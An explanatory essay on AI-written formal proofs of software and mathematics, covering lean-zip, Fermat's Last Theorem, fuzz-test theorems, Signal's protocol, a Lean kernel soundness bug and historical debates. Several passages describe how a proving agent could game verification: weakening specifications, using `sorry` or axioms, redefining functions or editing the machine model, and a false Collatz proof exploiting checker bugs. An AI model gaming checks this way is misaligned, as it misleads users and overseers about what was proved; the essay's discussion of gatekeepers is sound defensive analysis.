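Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested the verified lean-zip code by removing its theorems and asking a Claude agent, which did not know the code was verified, to attack it. In about 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory error in lean-zip's own code, but it found that a 156-byte file could crash the program if the size recorded for its contents was enormous. The part of the program that reads archive files had no proofs.

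It also found an overflow in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program relies on. To store *n* bytes, the runtime requests 24 + *n* bytes of memory. If *n* is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps around to 23, and the program then tries to write far more than 23 bytes into that space. The theorem about lean-zip assumes that the runtime works, so it does not rule out this bug.

Applying the same idea to machine code removes the runtime from the trusted base. Gopinathan's *FizzBuzz at the Frontier* (2026) describes agents that wrote and tuned 1,053 lines of assembly for FizzBuzz, a counting game in which "Fizz" replaces multiples of 3, "Buzz" multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" multiples of both. Their program printed at least 334 gigabytes a second in every timed run, more than the best human-written program on the same computer. The program's correctness theorem requires the bytes that arrive to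 match a short definition of the game exactly, for any number of lines, so the agents could change only how the program produced them. But the agents also built the description of the processor and Linux that the theorem depends on, and a mistake there could make a wrong program look right.

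## Having AI systems write the proofs

The agents that rewrote lean-zip and FizzBuzz also wrote the proofs, which used to be the most laborious part of verification. Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025) notes that CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler. In 2026, AI systems wrote millions of lines of proof about widely used software within weeks.

### Propose, check, retry

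An AI model writes a proof much as it writes a program. It proposes a text, a proof checker accepts or rejects it, and the error message goes into the next attempt. Take the earlier example, that reversing a list twice gives back the original. In Lean, where `++` joins two lists, the definition and a first attempt might be:

```
def rev : List α → List α
  | []      => []
  | x :: xs => rev xs ++ [x]

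theorem rev_rev (xs : List α) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by
  induction xs with
  | nil          => rfl
  | cons x xs ih => simp [rev, ih]
```

The last line tells Lean to simplify the goal using the definition of `rev` and the assumption `ih`, which is that the theorem already holds for the shorter list. Lean accepts the case of the empty list but gets stuck on the other one, and prints what is left to prove:

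```
ih : rev (rev xs) = xs
⊢ rev (rev xs ++ [x]) = x :: xs
```

The assumption doesn't apply, because the goal has an extra `[x]` inside the outer `rev`. This shows which helper theorem is missing, so the second attempt adds it:

```
theorem rev_snoc (ys : List α) (x : α) : rev (ys ++ [x]) = x :: rev ys := by
  induction ys with
  | nil          => rfl
  | cons y ys ih => simp [rev, ih]
```

Lean accepts the helper theorem. Once the AI model adds `rev_snoc` to the list of facts in the last line of the main proof, Lean accepts that too. Many error messages are less informative than this one, but an agent can make thousands of attempts.

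The same loop works with annotation-based verifiers. Dafny's developers built dafny-annotator, which combines an AI model with a search strategy to add the invariants and other annotations Dafny needs. Dafny rejects any suggested invariant that is wrong.

Agents writing a long proof also need a way to coordinate their work. In 2026 Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers satisfy *a*^*n* + *b*^*n* = *c*^*n* for any *n* above 2. According to Anthropic, the first attempts failed because the agents quickly lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded on a platform called Prove2Me, which keeps a graph of theorem statements and their dependencies, so an agent can work on one statement while others work on different ones. Dozens of agents finished the proof in 11 days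 and wrote 13 million lines of Lean.

This division of labour is possible because an agent can use a stated theorem without reading its proof. Similarly, an agent that proves something about a function needs only the preconditions and postconditions of the functions it calls.

### Where invention does harm

AI models sometimes make things up, but in a proof this only wastes computing time. If an agent cites a theorem that doesn't exist, Lean reports an unknown name, and if it misapplies a real theorem, the step fails and the agent has to try again.

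Nothing similar protects the specification. If an AI model invents an assumption there, such as that a list is never empty, the proof still succeeds but covers less than people think. Tolmach and Klaus add that when a program has a bug, an agent rewarded for finishing proofs has an incentive to replace the correct statement, which can't be proved, with a weaker one that may be provable.

They cite several measurements of the size of the problem. One agent wrote formal versions of graduate-level mathematical statements, of which 89.5% compiled in Lean but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. When AI models were tested on describing real systems, the leading ones scored close to 100% on syntax and about 46% on agreement with the code. FaithformBench, the source of the example with 3^*x* = 5, found that every specially trained model it tested sometimes silently turned a false statement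 into a provable one. This was worst in the models that were best at formalising correct statements. Perhaps training on correct mathematics teaches a model to produce true statements, whatever the original text says.

Better provers don't solve this problem and could make it slightly worse. If two assumptions in a specification have an obscure contradiction, a stronger prover is more likely to find it and use it in a proof.

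### What a gatekeeper must forbid

Suppose people have approved the right specification. An agent can still produce a file that Lean accepts without proving anything. For the list example, any one of these lines would do it:

```
axiom rev_rev (xs : List α) : rev (rev xs) = xs

theorem rev_rev (xs : List α) : rev (rev xs) = xs := by sorry

def rev (xs : List α) : List α := xs
```

An axiom is a statement that Lean accepts without proof, so the first line assumes the theorem. The word `sorry` is Lean's placeholder for an unfinished proof. During development, it lets an agent work on a later theorem before anyone has finished an earlier one, and Lean prints only a warning. The last line keeps the theorem's wording but redefines `rev` to return the list unchanged, which makes the proof trivial. An agent could make such a change innocently, for instance while tidying up definitions.

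A gatekeeper is a program outside the agents' control that accepts or rejects their proofs. It should compare the final statement with the approved one, including every definition the statement refers to. For software, those definitions include the machine model, which describes how the processor behaves. If an agent could edit that model so that reading outside an array did no harm, every program would become easy to prove safe. The gatekeeper should also have Lean list every axiom the proof relies on. This exposes any use of `sorry`, which Lean treats as an axiom.

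Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem went through checks of this kind. It uses only Lean's three standard axioms, and a tool called a comparator confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. Keles writes that the comparator is becoming the standard way to validate a new Lean proof. These checks don't help if an agent exploits a fault in the proof checker.

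### Anthropic and Theorem: from fuzz tests to theorems

Having to write a specification for each program makes it hard to verify a hundred libraries at once. In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem addressed this problem by using existing tests.

Fuzzing is a form of testing in which a program called a fuzzer runs software on huge numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. Google's OSS-Fuzz project does this for open-source libraries. Each library in the project has one or more fuzz tests, small functions that receive arbitrary bytes and pass them to the library. For a library that reads and writes images, a fuzz test might look like this:

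```
fuzz_test(data):
    image = decode(data)
    if image is valid:
        assert decode(encode(image)) == image
```

The test's author wants it to run without trouble on every input, but a fuzzer can only try some of them. The test is therefore most of a specification already. Replacing the fuzzer's inputs with "every input" gives a theorem:

```
for every byte string data shorter than 64 MB:
    fuzz_test(data) exits normally
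```

There are more than 2^500,000,000 such strings. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means that the program has no crash, memory-safety error or failed assertion. In the example, the theorem would therefore also show that encoding and decoding a valid image never changes it. For a fuzz test without assertions, the theorem covers only crashes and memory-safety errors.

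Claude proved theorems like this for 239 fuzz tests in 123 libraries. The proofs are about binaries compiled for RISC-V, an open processor design with a fairly simple set of instructions. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) puts their total length at about 180 million lines of Rocq, with roughly 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. (Keles writes of a billion lines, which may include discarded attempts.)

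Along the way, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Certain inputs made the library write past the end of a block of memory. A proof attempt finds such bugs because it must cover every path through the program, including those that no fuzzer's inputs have reached. When the agent can't prove an obligation, the values that make the obligation false often reveal an input that triggers a bug.

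Where Claude found a crashing bug that a fuzz test could trigger, the theorem that the binary never crashes can hold only for a repaired version. People who still run the old release don't benefit from the proof.

The theorems also don't cover code that the fuzz tests never reach. The study has about two tests per library on average, and an application may call functions that those tests don't use. A decoder that rejected every image would still satisfy the theorem in the example.

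Claude also proved some stronger results. It showed that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows the published standard for the format, RFC 1950. It also wrote an interpreter in Rust for a subset of Python and proved in Verus that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves. The proof doesn't establish that the description is accurate, so, as with Cedar, the researchers tested it, comparing the interpreter with CPython, the standard implementation, on more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The two agreed on 99.95% of them, and the disagreements, at least 850 or so, were all known edge cases.

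OpenNET lists multiple concurrent threads, dynamic linking, and hardware faults as things the work does not formalise. A dynamically linked program loads its libraries when it starts instead of carrying its own copy of them. Omitting dynamic linking matters a good deal because, according to Anthropic and Theorem, most people run these libraries on x86 or Arm processors and link them dynamically against glibc. The proved binaries used musl, a simpler C library.

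Strictly, then, the theorems don't cover the binaries that most people run, but they are still strong evidence about the memory safety of those binaries. Most memory errors come from the library's C code, which is the same on every processor, and an error there would usually have shown up in the RISC-V binary too. The theorems are much weaker evidence about compiler bugs on other processors or faults in glibc.

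### Zellic: towards ordinary Linux programs

The security company Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to close this gap. They started a project in mid-September 2026, using leading AI models guided by human experts, and published the first results on 30 October. The project produced Leip's proof about an x86 program linked with glibc, described in the previous section.

The x86 instruction set is much harder to describe than RISC-V's. Glibc adds to the difficulty, because before reaching the programmer's own code, a plain C program on x86 with glibc executes about ten times as many different instructions as its counterpart on RISC-V with musl.

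So far Zellic's machine model handles only single-threaded programs that carry their own copy of every library, so it also lacks dynamic linking. The result covers a small program rather than a large collection of libraries. Its main value is probably that later proofs can reuse the team's description of x86 and Linux, its vocabulary for stating properties, and its many helper theorems.

### AlphaProof Code: proving Signal's secrecy

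A messaging app that never crashes can still reveal its users' messages. In November 2026 Google DeepMind proved more demanding properties than the absence of crashes for libsignal, the library that implements the Signal messaging app's encryption protocol.

In AlphaProof Code, the system that did this, one agent writes the specification in Lean with guidance from people, who decide what to prove. Prover agents then search for proofs without human help. The proofs are about machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm instruction set that nearly all phones use, so the system also needs a formal description of those instructions. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel has checked it against the approved specification.

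Chaudhuri and colleagues report proofs about two parts of the protocol. PQXDH is the handshake in which two phones agree on a secret key, and its design is meant to withstand attackers with quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then keeps replacing the keys as the conversation goes on. The proofs establish four properties:

- handshake secrecy: an eavesdropper cannot learn the key that the two phones agree on;
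- authentication: each side is really talking to the person it thinks it is;
- forward secrecy: somebody who steals the current keys cannot read earlier messages;
- post-compromise security: after such a theft, the conversation becomes secret again once the phones have exchanged fresh keys.

Some of the proofs are symbolic. They assume that encryption is perfect, so that only the right key can decrypt a message, and they can show that the protocol has no logical flaw, such as one that lets an attacker replay an old message. Other proofs are computational, which means they treat messages as strings of bits and show that any efficient attack on the protocol could be used to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers believe to be hard. Nobody has proved that these problems are hard, so the computational proofs, like most modern cryptography, depend on that belief.

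The more unusual part of the Signal result is its link to the machine code, although *Google DeepMind AI engineers conjure mathematical proof of Signal's encryption protocol* (Ferreira, 2026) presents the result as a proof of the protocol. A protocol can be secure as designed while the code that implements it fails to delete an old key, and a proof about the design alone would not reveal that error. Chaudhuri and colleagues say their proofs are the first to connect security guarantees of this sort to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation.

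To test whether the specification could detect real mistakes, they also took a separate copy of the code and restored two bugs that Signal's developers had fixed. In both cases, according to Schock's *AlphaProof Code: KI beweist Signal-Verschlüsselung* (2026), the system produced a machine-checked proof that the altered version was insecure. This is stronger evidence than a failure to prove the code secure, because an agent may also fail to prove a true statement. However, two bugs is a small sample, and both were already known.

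The proofs cover less than the headlines suggest. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) points out that they cover a harness, a small program built around the libsignal library for verification. The harness sets up sessions between two people and exchanges messages. The proofs don't cover group chats or anything else in libsignal that the harness doesn't use. They also don't cover the rest of the app, which handles messages after decryption and could still leak them.

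The sources give different lengths for the proof. Chaudhuri and colleagues give about 6.5 million lines, while the announcement's summary in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) says "over three million". The two numbers don't strictly contradict each other, and the smaller one may be an earlier count or leave out some files. The length doesn't affect the strength of the result, because Lean has to check every line that the theorem depends on.

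The more important number is the 26,000 lines of specifications and processor description that people have to trust.

### How much effort this saves

Five people spent four weeks on the Signal proof, or about 0.4 person-years, which is a fiftieth of the 20 person-years that seL4's proof took. The two theorems are very different, and the Signal figure probably excludes the earlier work of building AlphaProof Code, whereas seL4's includes the work on reusable tools. Still, such differences seem unlikely to explain a factor of fifty.

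A compiler proof from early 2026 allows a closer comparison with human work. CertiCoq is a verified compiler for programs written in Rocq. Zoe Paraskevopoulou, one of its developers, had Claude Code prove the correctness of a pass that names every intermediate result, so that `f(g(x))` becomes `y = g(x)` followed by `f(y)`. Human experts had earlier spent several months proving a closely related pass correct, and their proof was about 5,300 lines. Claude Code's proof took about 96 hours and was about 7,800 lines. Paraskevopoulou guided the work but wrote none of the proof. Claude Code had the human proof as a template, so the comparison somewhat overstates its ability, but much verification work consists of adapting an existing proof to a similar program.

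This ability is recent. The Monad blockchain's developers report on category.xyz that a Rocq proof took four person-weeks in July 2025, when agents were little help. Soon after Anthropic released Claude Code, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* found that the tool could complete many complex proof steps on its own but still needed a human "project manager" to guide it. By the autumn of 2026, agents were finishing proofs of millions of lines with only occasional direction.

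AI provers now score close to the maximum on benchmarks of proof writing. The company Logical Intelligence reports that its prover, Aleph, solved 99.4% of PutnamBench, a set of formalised problems from a difficult mathematics competition for American and Canadian university students. Such scores are limited evidence of how well a prover would handle software, because each benchmark problem comes with a statement that somebody has already formalised, and competition problems have fairly short solutions. A proof about a large program needs thousands of helper theorems that nobody has stated yet.

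Agents can also write a small program and its proof together. In one recent experiment, an agent used Rocq to write an interpreter for all 47 instructions of the basic RISC-V set. It finished in 30 minutes, with 1,859 lines of verified Rocq, and then automatically converted them into 2,848 lines of C++. The program passed all 265 tests and did not crash or hang during 12 hours of fuzzing. However, an AI model also wrote the specifications and tests, so it could have misread an instruction the same way in the program, the specifications and the tests.

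The number of lines in a proof used to be a reasonable guide to its cost, but it no longer is. Claude's proofs for the 123 libraries contain about 33 lines per machine instruction, while seL4's contain 23 per line of C. One line of C usually compiles to several instructions, so Claude's proofs are much longer for the same amount of code. No person has to write or read the extra lines, though producing them takes computing time. Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem took about six billion tokens (words or parts of words) of output. About 7% of its substantive lines came from the failed early attempts, and Lean checks those as readily as the rest.

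### What still takes people's time

People spend most of their remaining time on the parts that a proof checker can't verify. They have to choose which property to prove and decide what to assume an attacker can do. For the Signal proof, they also had to make sure that 26,000 lines of definitions were right. At 200 lines an hour, one careful reading would take one person more than three working weeks.

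Some of that work is reusable. The second library that DeepMind verifies on the same processor should need much less human reading than the first, because the description of the processor will already exist. As with lean-zip, if the specification stays the same, a change to the program needs no new human review.

Stating a property precisely can expose design bugs before there is any code to verify. Monad's developers began formalising a rule about whether accounts can pay their transaction fees when they had only a written design, and within a few weeks they found a bug in it. Their first proof was about a simplified description, and they later proved that the C++ function that performs the check is equivalent to that description. An agent could now do much of that proving, but somebody still had to decide that unpaid fees were the problem to guard against.

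## Judging a claim that software is verified

AI systems now write proofs much faster than people can read them, so most users of verified software will know the proof only from a sentence on a vendor's website. Suppose an invented company sells a library that reads spreadsheet files and advertises it with the words "our file parser is formally verified". To find out what that means, a buyer can ask:

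1. What property does the theorem state?
2. Which code is it about?
3. Which inputs does it cover?
4. What does it assume about the machine?
5. Which checker accepted the proof, and which axioms does the proof use?
6. Which parts of the product does the proof leave out?
7. Is the version on sale the same as the version in the proof?

It is easiest to start by asking for the theorem. A vendor who can't produce one has probably just tested the parser thoroughly or run a bug finder on it. Suppose this vendor can, and the theorem amounts to:

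```
for every file shorter than 1,000,000 bytes:
    parse(file) never reads or writes memory outside its own data
```

This property is useful because it means an attacker can't use a memory error in `parse` to take over the buyer's computer with a malicious file. But the parser could still read 1500 as 15, or never finish, and a parser that rejected every file would satisfy the theorem. A buyer who mainly worries about wrong totals needs a different theorem, for example that saving any spreadsheet and reading it back gives the same spreadsheet. Even that would cover only files saved by the vendor's own software.

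`parse` might be the function that customers run or a Lean version written to resemble it. If it is a Lean version, the buyer needs to know how the vendor compared the two, and random testing like Amazon's for Cedar would be a good answer. Many spreadsheet files are also ZIP archives, so other code, which the proof may not cover, may unpack the file before `parse` runs. lean-zip's proof did not cover its archive reader, which caused the crash described in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*. The agent that found the crash still called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe codebases it had analysed.

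The limit of a million bytes matters because real spreadsheets are often larger. If the product rejects longer files before calling `parse`, the limit does no harm. But if the vendor assumed that nobody would open a longer file, an attacker can exceed the limit by padding a malicious file with blanks.

Assumptions about the machine are harder to spot. For example, the proof might assume unlimited stack memory, which a program uses to keep track of unfinished function calls. A formula with a few hundred thousand nested brackets could exhaust the real stack and crash the parser without contradicting the theorem.

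The buyer should also rerun the proof check and list the axioms the proof uses. *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) shows that an unexpected axiom can hide a contradiction. Lean can evaluate an expression from its logical definition, or it can run compiled code, in which case it records an extra axiom. For a one-byte piece of a text at an extremely distant position, the definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code gave the whole text. Ilunga used this contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. Lean's developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Lean's kernel, which checks proofs, was not at fault, and the extra axiom appeared in the list of axioms.

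The last two questions are about the product as a whole. The code that recalculates formulas or draws the table may have no proofs at all. The vendor may have proved version 3.0 but now sell version 3.4, or may have compiled the same source with different settings. If the proof is about a binary, the buyer can compare that file with the one in the product. If it is about source code, the buyer can rebuild the product from that source.

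The vendor could truthfully advertise only that `parse` in version 3.0 has no memory errors on files under a million bytes, provided the stack never runs out. This claim is much narrower than "our file parser is formally verified", but it is still more than most vendors could prove.

### Where verified systems have failed

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, looked for bugs in three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps data on several servers and uses a verified protocol to make the servers agree, or at least to show changes in a sensible order. The team spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it under difficult conditions, such as duplicated network packets and failed disk operations. They found 16 bugs:

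| Where the bug was | Bugs | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Code for network messages | 5 | Wrong assumptions about how messages arrive or what they contain |
| Code for saving and recovering data | 3 | Wrong assumptions about crashes and disk errors |
| Handling of resource limits | 3 | Messages or lists that grew too large |
| Specification | 2 | Conditions too weak to catch certain errors |
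| Verification tools | 3 | Two could report success wrongly, one stopped the prover from running |
| Verified protocols | 0 | |

The first three rows make up what Fonseca and colleagues call the shim layer, the code that connects a verified program to the network and the operating system. Verdi, for example, erased its old saved copy before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. In another case, a client could put a line break and a second command inside an ordinary request, and the server would run both.

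One of the resource bugs is the stack problem from the spreadsheet example. If a Verdi server went offline and fell more than 500,000 requests behind, another server crashed because the recursive function it used to list the missed requests ran out of stack memory. Rocq had generated that function from verified code, and the proof was valid but did not cover stack use.

The worst bug in the tools affected IronFleet. Its build program read Dafny's message that there were no errors but missed the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. It therefore reported the code as verified, whatever the code did. The crash occurred because the distribution included 32-bit libraries with a 64-bit prover. A buyer can catch this sort of failure in minutes by running the tools on something false and checking that verification fails.

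One of the specification bugs was also in IronFleet, whose specification did not require that a repeated request take effect only once. Fonseca and colleagues disabled the protection against repeats by changing seven lines, and the program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they already knew about this and did not consider it a bug, though they added a comment to the code. Chapar's developers correctly replied that their guarantee holds if the network behaves as the proof assumes, but that guarantee doesn't protect a user whose network duplicates packets.

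It is impressive that nobody found a protocol bug, because such protocols are notoriously hard to implement. Fonseca and colleagues also sampled a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. The comparison is rough, because the unverified systems were much larger and had far more users, and three research prototypes are a small sample. But CompCert's early bugs were also outside its verified passes. This suggests checking the code just outside the spreadsheet parser's proof before checking the proof itself.

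### A false proof that passed two checkers

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid Lean proof, made with AI help, that the Collatz conjecture is false. According to the conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive searches have found no exception. Lean's kernel nevertheless accepted the proof, and so did nanoda, an independent checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

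De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that it combined two unrelated bugs. Lean lets users define types whose values contain collections of the same type, such as a folder that contains a list of folders. To handle such a definition, the kernel generates a simpler helper type. If the collection type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared from the helper type, and the kernel never checked what the user had supplied for it. An ill-formed expression there could lead to a contradiction, from which any statement can be proved.

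Nanoda did check that place, but it had its own bug. When an expression extracted a field from a record, nanoda did not verify the name of the record's type. The Collatz proof contained such an expression in the place the kernel did not check. Bailey's project had fixed the nanoda bug about a week earlier, but the version that accepted the proof predated the fix. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug.

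On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the Collatz proof to a short proof of "false", and Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the report. The comparator, which checks that a proof's statement is the approved one, would not have helped, according to Lean's release notes (2026). People were unlikely to trigger the bug by accident, because the part of Lean that processes typed input checks the missing parameter, and only a program that sends definitions straight to the kernel can bypass that check. Some users therefore suggested restricting such programs, but de Moura argued that the kernel must reject bad definitions wherever they come from.

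The bug hunt that followed continued into August. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI found several more mistakes in the kernel using an AI system specialised in cybersecurity. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recalls a short spike of bugs in Lean's other checkers and in other proof assistants.

Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, thinks the underlying mistake was to put so much into the kernel (*Why is it all in the kernel?*, 2026). He points out that Isabelle builds recursive types and functions from a few basic axioms, outside the kernel, so a mistake can make a construction fail but can't introduce a contradiction. Lean's kernel instead accepts these types as primitive, which is less work for its developers but leaves more code to trust. Paulson concedes that Isabelle has also had soundness bugs, and he recommends HOL Light or HOL4, which have even simpler kernels, to people who care most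 about soundness.

Paulson is also sceptical of second checkers, and knew of no case of one catching an error that the main kernel had missed. Two days later, de Moura reported that nanoda caught all the mistakes that OpenAI's system had found. Nobody had used those mistakes in a published proof, but they are good evidence that a second checker helps. The case for small kernels seems stronger, since the Collatz bug was in the sort of code that Isabelle keeps outside its kernel. In August, Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, released a tool that builds every kind of recursive Lean type from five basic ones, which is close to what Paulson wants.

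Breitner then had Claude, under close supervision, write a new checker, con-leche, and prove it consistent. De Moura announced its release on 15 October in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026). Claude proved that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and proofs, they can all be interpreted as statements about sets that are true together. No such interpretation exists for "false", so con-leche can never accept a proof of it. The theorem assumes that the underlying set theory is itself consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel showed that a consistent system of this strength can't prove its own consistency.

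Lean's official kernel checked the consistency proof, so a bug in that kernel could have let a wrong proof through, but only if the proof happened to exploit it. A bug in Lean's compiler or runtime seems the greater danger, since con-leche depends on both. Breitner therefore used AI to translate con-leche into a Rust program, con-ron, and proved that the translation refines the original algorithm. An error would now have to affect two different compilers and runtimes in the same way to get past both checkers.

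A buyer can run all of these with one command, `lake check --paranoid`. Con-leche checks Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in around 100 seconds. In November, people used it to check the AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis. But de Moura warns that the current way of passing proofs to external checkers does not scale to the largest projects, some of which exceed 50 million lines.

Checker bugs are serious, but they are probably not the most likely reason a vendor's claim would be misleading. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked.

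### Has Lean checked the advertised theorem?

A more common problem is that the checker has accepted a proof of something other than the claim. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard addresses this in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) with four questions for AI-generated Lean code. Does the formal statement match the informal one? Does the code compile? Does it use only the standard axioms? Does a second checker also accept the proof?

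Buzzard's example of a wrong statement looks like Fermat's Last Theorem:

```
∀ a b c n : ℕ, n ≥ 3 → a^n + b^n ≠ c^n
```

In Lean, ℕ includes zero, so *a* = *b* = *c* = 0 is a counterexample. People would notice this mistake quickly, because nobody could prove the statement. It is harder to notice when a correct proof is of a lesser result than the one claimed. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. In one paper, OpenAI claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the Lean code proves only one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the conjecture, but a reader who hears that the paper "comes with Lean code" could easily assume that it does.

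Some statements are also too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the building blocks of all finite symmetries. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most exceptional groups. The best evidence that they are right is that the proof succeeded, since an incorrect list of groups would probably make the theorem false. A successful proof is not similar evidence that a theorem about a parser is strong enough, because a weaker theorem is easier to prove.

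Compiling the code can also require a powerful computer. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory compiling Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and Anthropic had to provide a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A buyer of software with a proof of that size should budget for a similar machine or pay somebody independent to compile the proof.

Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* applies Buzzard's questions to the website's own work, covering 26 Lean files behind pages that describe their results as machine-checked. Six checkers accepted every file, but two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and thirteen statements on the pages claimed more than the files proved. This is a small sample from one site, but it suggests that people should spend more time comparing claims with theorems than adding checkers.

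### The objection that machines are physical

In 1988 the philosopher James Fetzer argued in *Program verification* that no proof can guarantee what a running program will do. He reasoned that people can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical process, and people can learn how it behaves only from experience. Fetzer was mainly criticizing Hoare, who had written that one can, in principle, deduce all the consequences of executing a program from its text.

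Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989), in *Editorial Process Verification*, called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous". They accused him of attacking a straw man, saying their field had never promised an absolute guarantee. Fetzer replied that verification was not useless, but that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it can guarantee a program's performance. The two sides seem to have disagreed less than their tone suggests.

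The logician Jon Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treated verification as applied mathematics. An engineer who calculates whether a bridge will stand also reasons about a mathematical description, and the result holds for the real bridge only as far as the description fits it. If this limit ruled out verifying programs, it would also rule out bridge calculations. Barwise thought that descriptions of computers were better than most, because people build computers and understand well how programs control them. But he also found that researchers in the field often failed to distinguish the description from the machine.

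Fetzer was therefore right about what a proof can establish. No theorem can rule out a faulty chip, and seL4's cache maintenance bug showed that a kernel can crash even when its theorem is valid. So each assumption about the machine needs its own evidence. For a processor description, this could mean running millions of instructions on the real chip and comparing the results with the description. Our spreadsheet vendor should be able to describe such tests.

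### Proofs that nobody reads

De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979), in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs*, raised a different objection, that proofs about programs could never earn the same trust as proofs in mathematics because they are long and dull and nobody reads them. Mathematicians believe a theorem because other mathematicians have read the proof, explained it to each other, generalised it and used the result elsewhere. Even this process took eleven years to find the flaw in Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem.

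De Millo and colleagues imagined a programmer who gives a 300-line program to an automatic verifier and returns a few hours later to find a 20,000-line proof and the message "VERIFIED". They were sure this would never happen with real software, and they argued that changing a single line could make the whole proof worthless. Agents now routinely produce proofs of this kind, and lean-zip's agents repaired theirs after every change. A proof checker also does the tedious reading that De Millo and colleagues thought nobody would do.

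Their stronger argument was that the programmer in their story would know that the program was provably correct, but not under what conditions it would work or what would happen outside them. They also feared that designers who trusted a proof would remove other safeguards. The designers of Euclid, a programming language meant for verified software, had made no special provision for handling run-time errors, because verified programs should not have any. The bugs in lean-zip's archive reader and in Lean's runtime are good reasons to keep testing verified software and to limit the damage it can do if it fails.

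The specification still needs human readers, and in November 2026 Keles renewed the objection on that point. When researchers called CompCert or seL4 verified, others could reasonably assume that the theorems were meaningful, because the researchers' reputations depended on it, experts reviewed the work, and other people built on it. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers can't keep up. Keles wants people to stop using the phrase and instead name the properties they have proved.

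The 1000-fold figure is only a guess, but the problem is real. Experts examined the Collatz proof and exposed it within days, partly because it claimed to settle a famous conjecture. Few people would examine an obscure spreadsheet parser so closely. Many proofs can share one description of a processor, but each product still has its own specification.

De Millo and colleagues added that a specification is a useful check only if somebody writes it independently of the program. This matters more now that AI models sometimes copy a program's mistakes into its specification. So a buyer should also ask the spreadsheet vendor who wrote the specification, whether they worked from the published file format or the code, and who outside the company has read the specification.

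## Use in commercial software: where, where not, and why

Few buyers will ever ask a vendor these questions, because hardly any commercial software comes with a proof. A handful of industries do use verification routinely, and comparing them with the rest helps explain why it hasn't spread further.

### The industries that use proofs

Chip designers adopted proofs early. In 1994 a mathematics professor noticed that Intel's Pentium processor sometimes divided wrongly. It computed 4,195,835 / 3,145,727 as about 1.33374 instead of 1.33382, because a table inside the division circuit lacked five entries. Intel set aside $475 million to replace the chips and later hired specialists to prove its arithmetic circuits correct. In 2009 Intel's engineers reported that proofs had replaced much of the testing of the Core i7's arithmetic circuits. Designers across the industry also use solvers to check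 that an optimised circuit computes the same function as the original.

*Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (Chiari, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) contrasts chip design with software, where formal methods long remained in niches such as railways and aerospace. Chips are easier to verify because a circuit has a fixed amount of memory, which suits automatic tools. Chip manufacturers also have a stronger motive, since they can't repair a faulty circuit with an update.

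Railway suppliers have used the B method since the driverless Line 14 in Paris. In aviation, Airbus checks flight software with Astrée, and the association Formal Methods Europe also lists the company as a user of the CompCert compiler. British air traffic controllers use iFACTS, a system of about 250,000 lines written and verified in SPARK. Cryptography is another good fit, because the routines are short and seldom change, and a published standard defines exactly what they must compute. Firefox, the Linux kernel and Python all include verified code from HACL\*.

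*Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) surveys verified systems outside the laboratory. Using a questionnaire and references in the literature, the team found 65 candidates, of which 32 met their criteria. Nineteen of the 32 are compilers, libraries or operating systems, and seven serve aviation, transport or nuclear power. The team found no desktop applications or healthcare systems, and no verified graphical user interfaces except in research prototypes.

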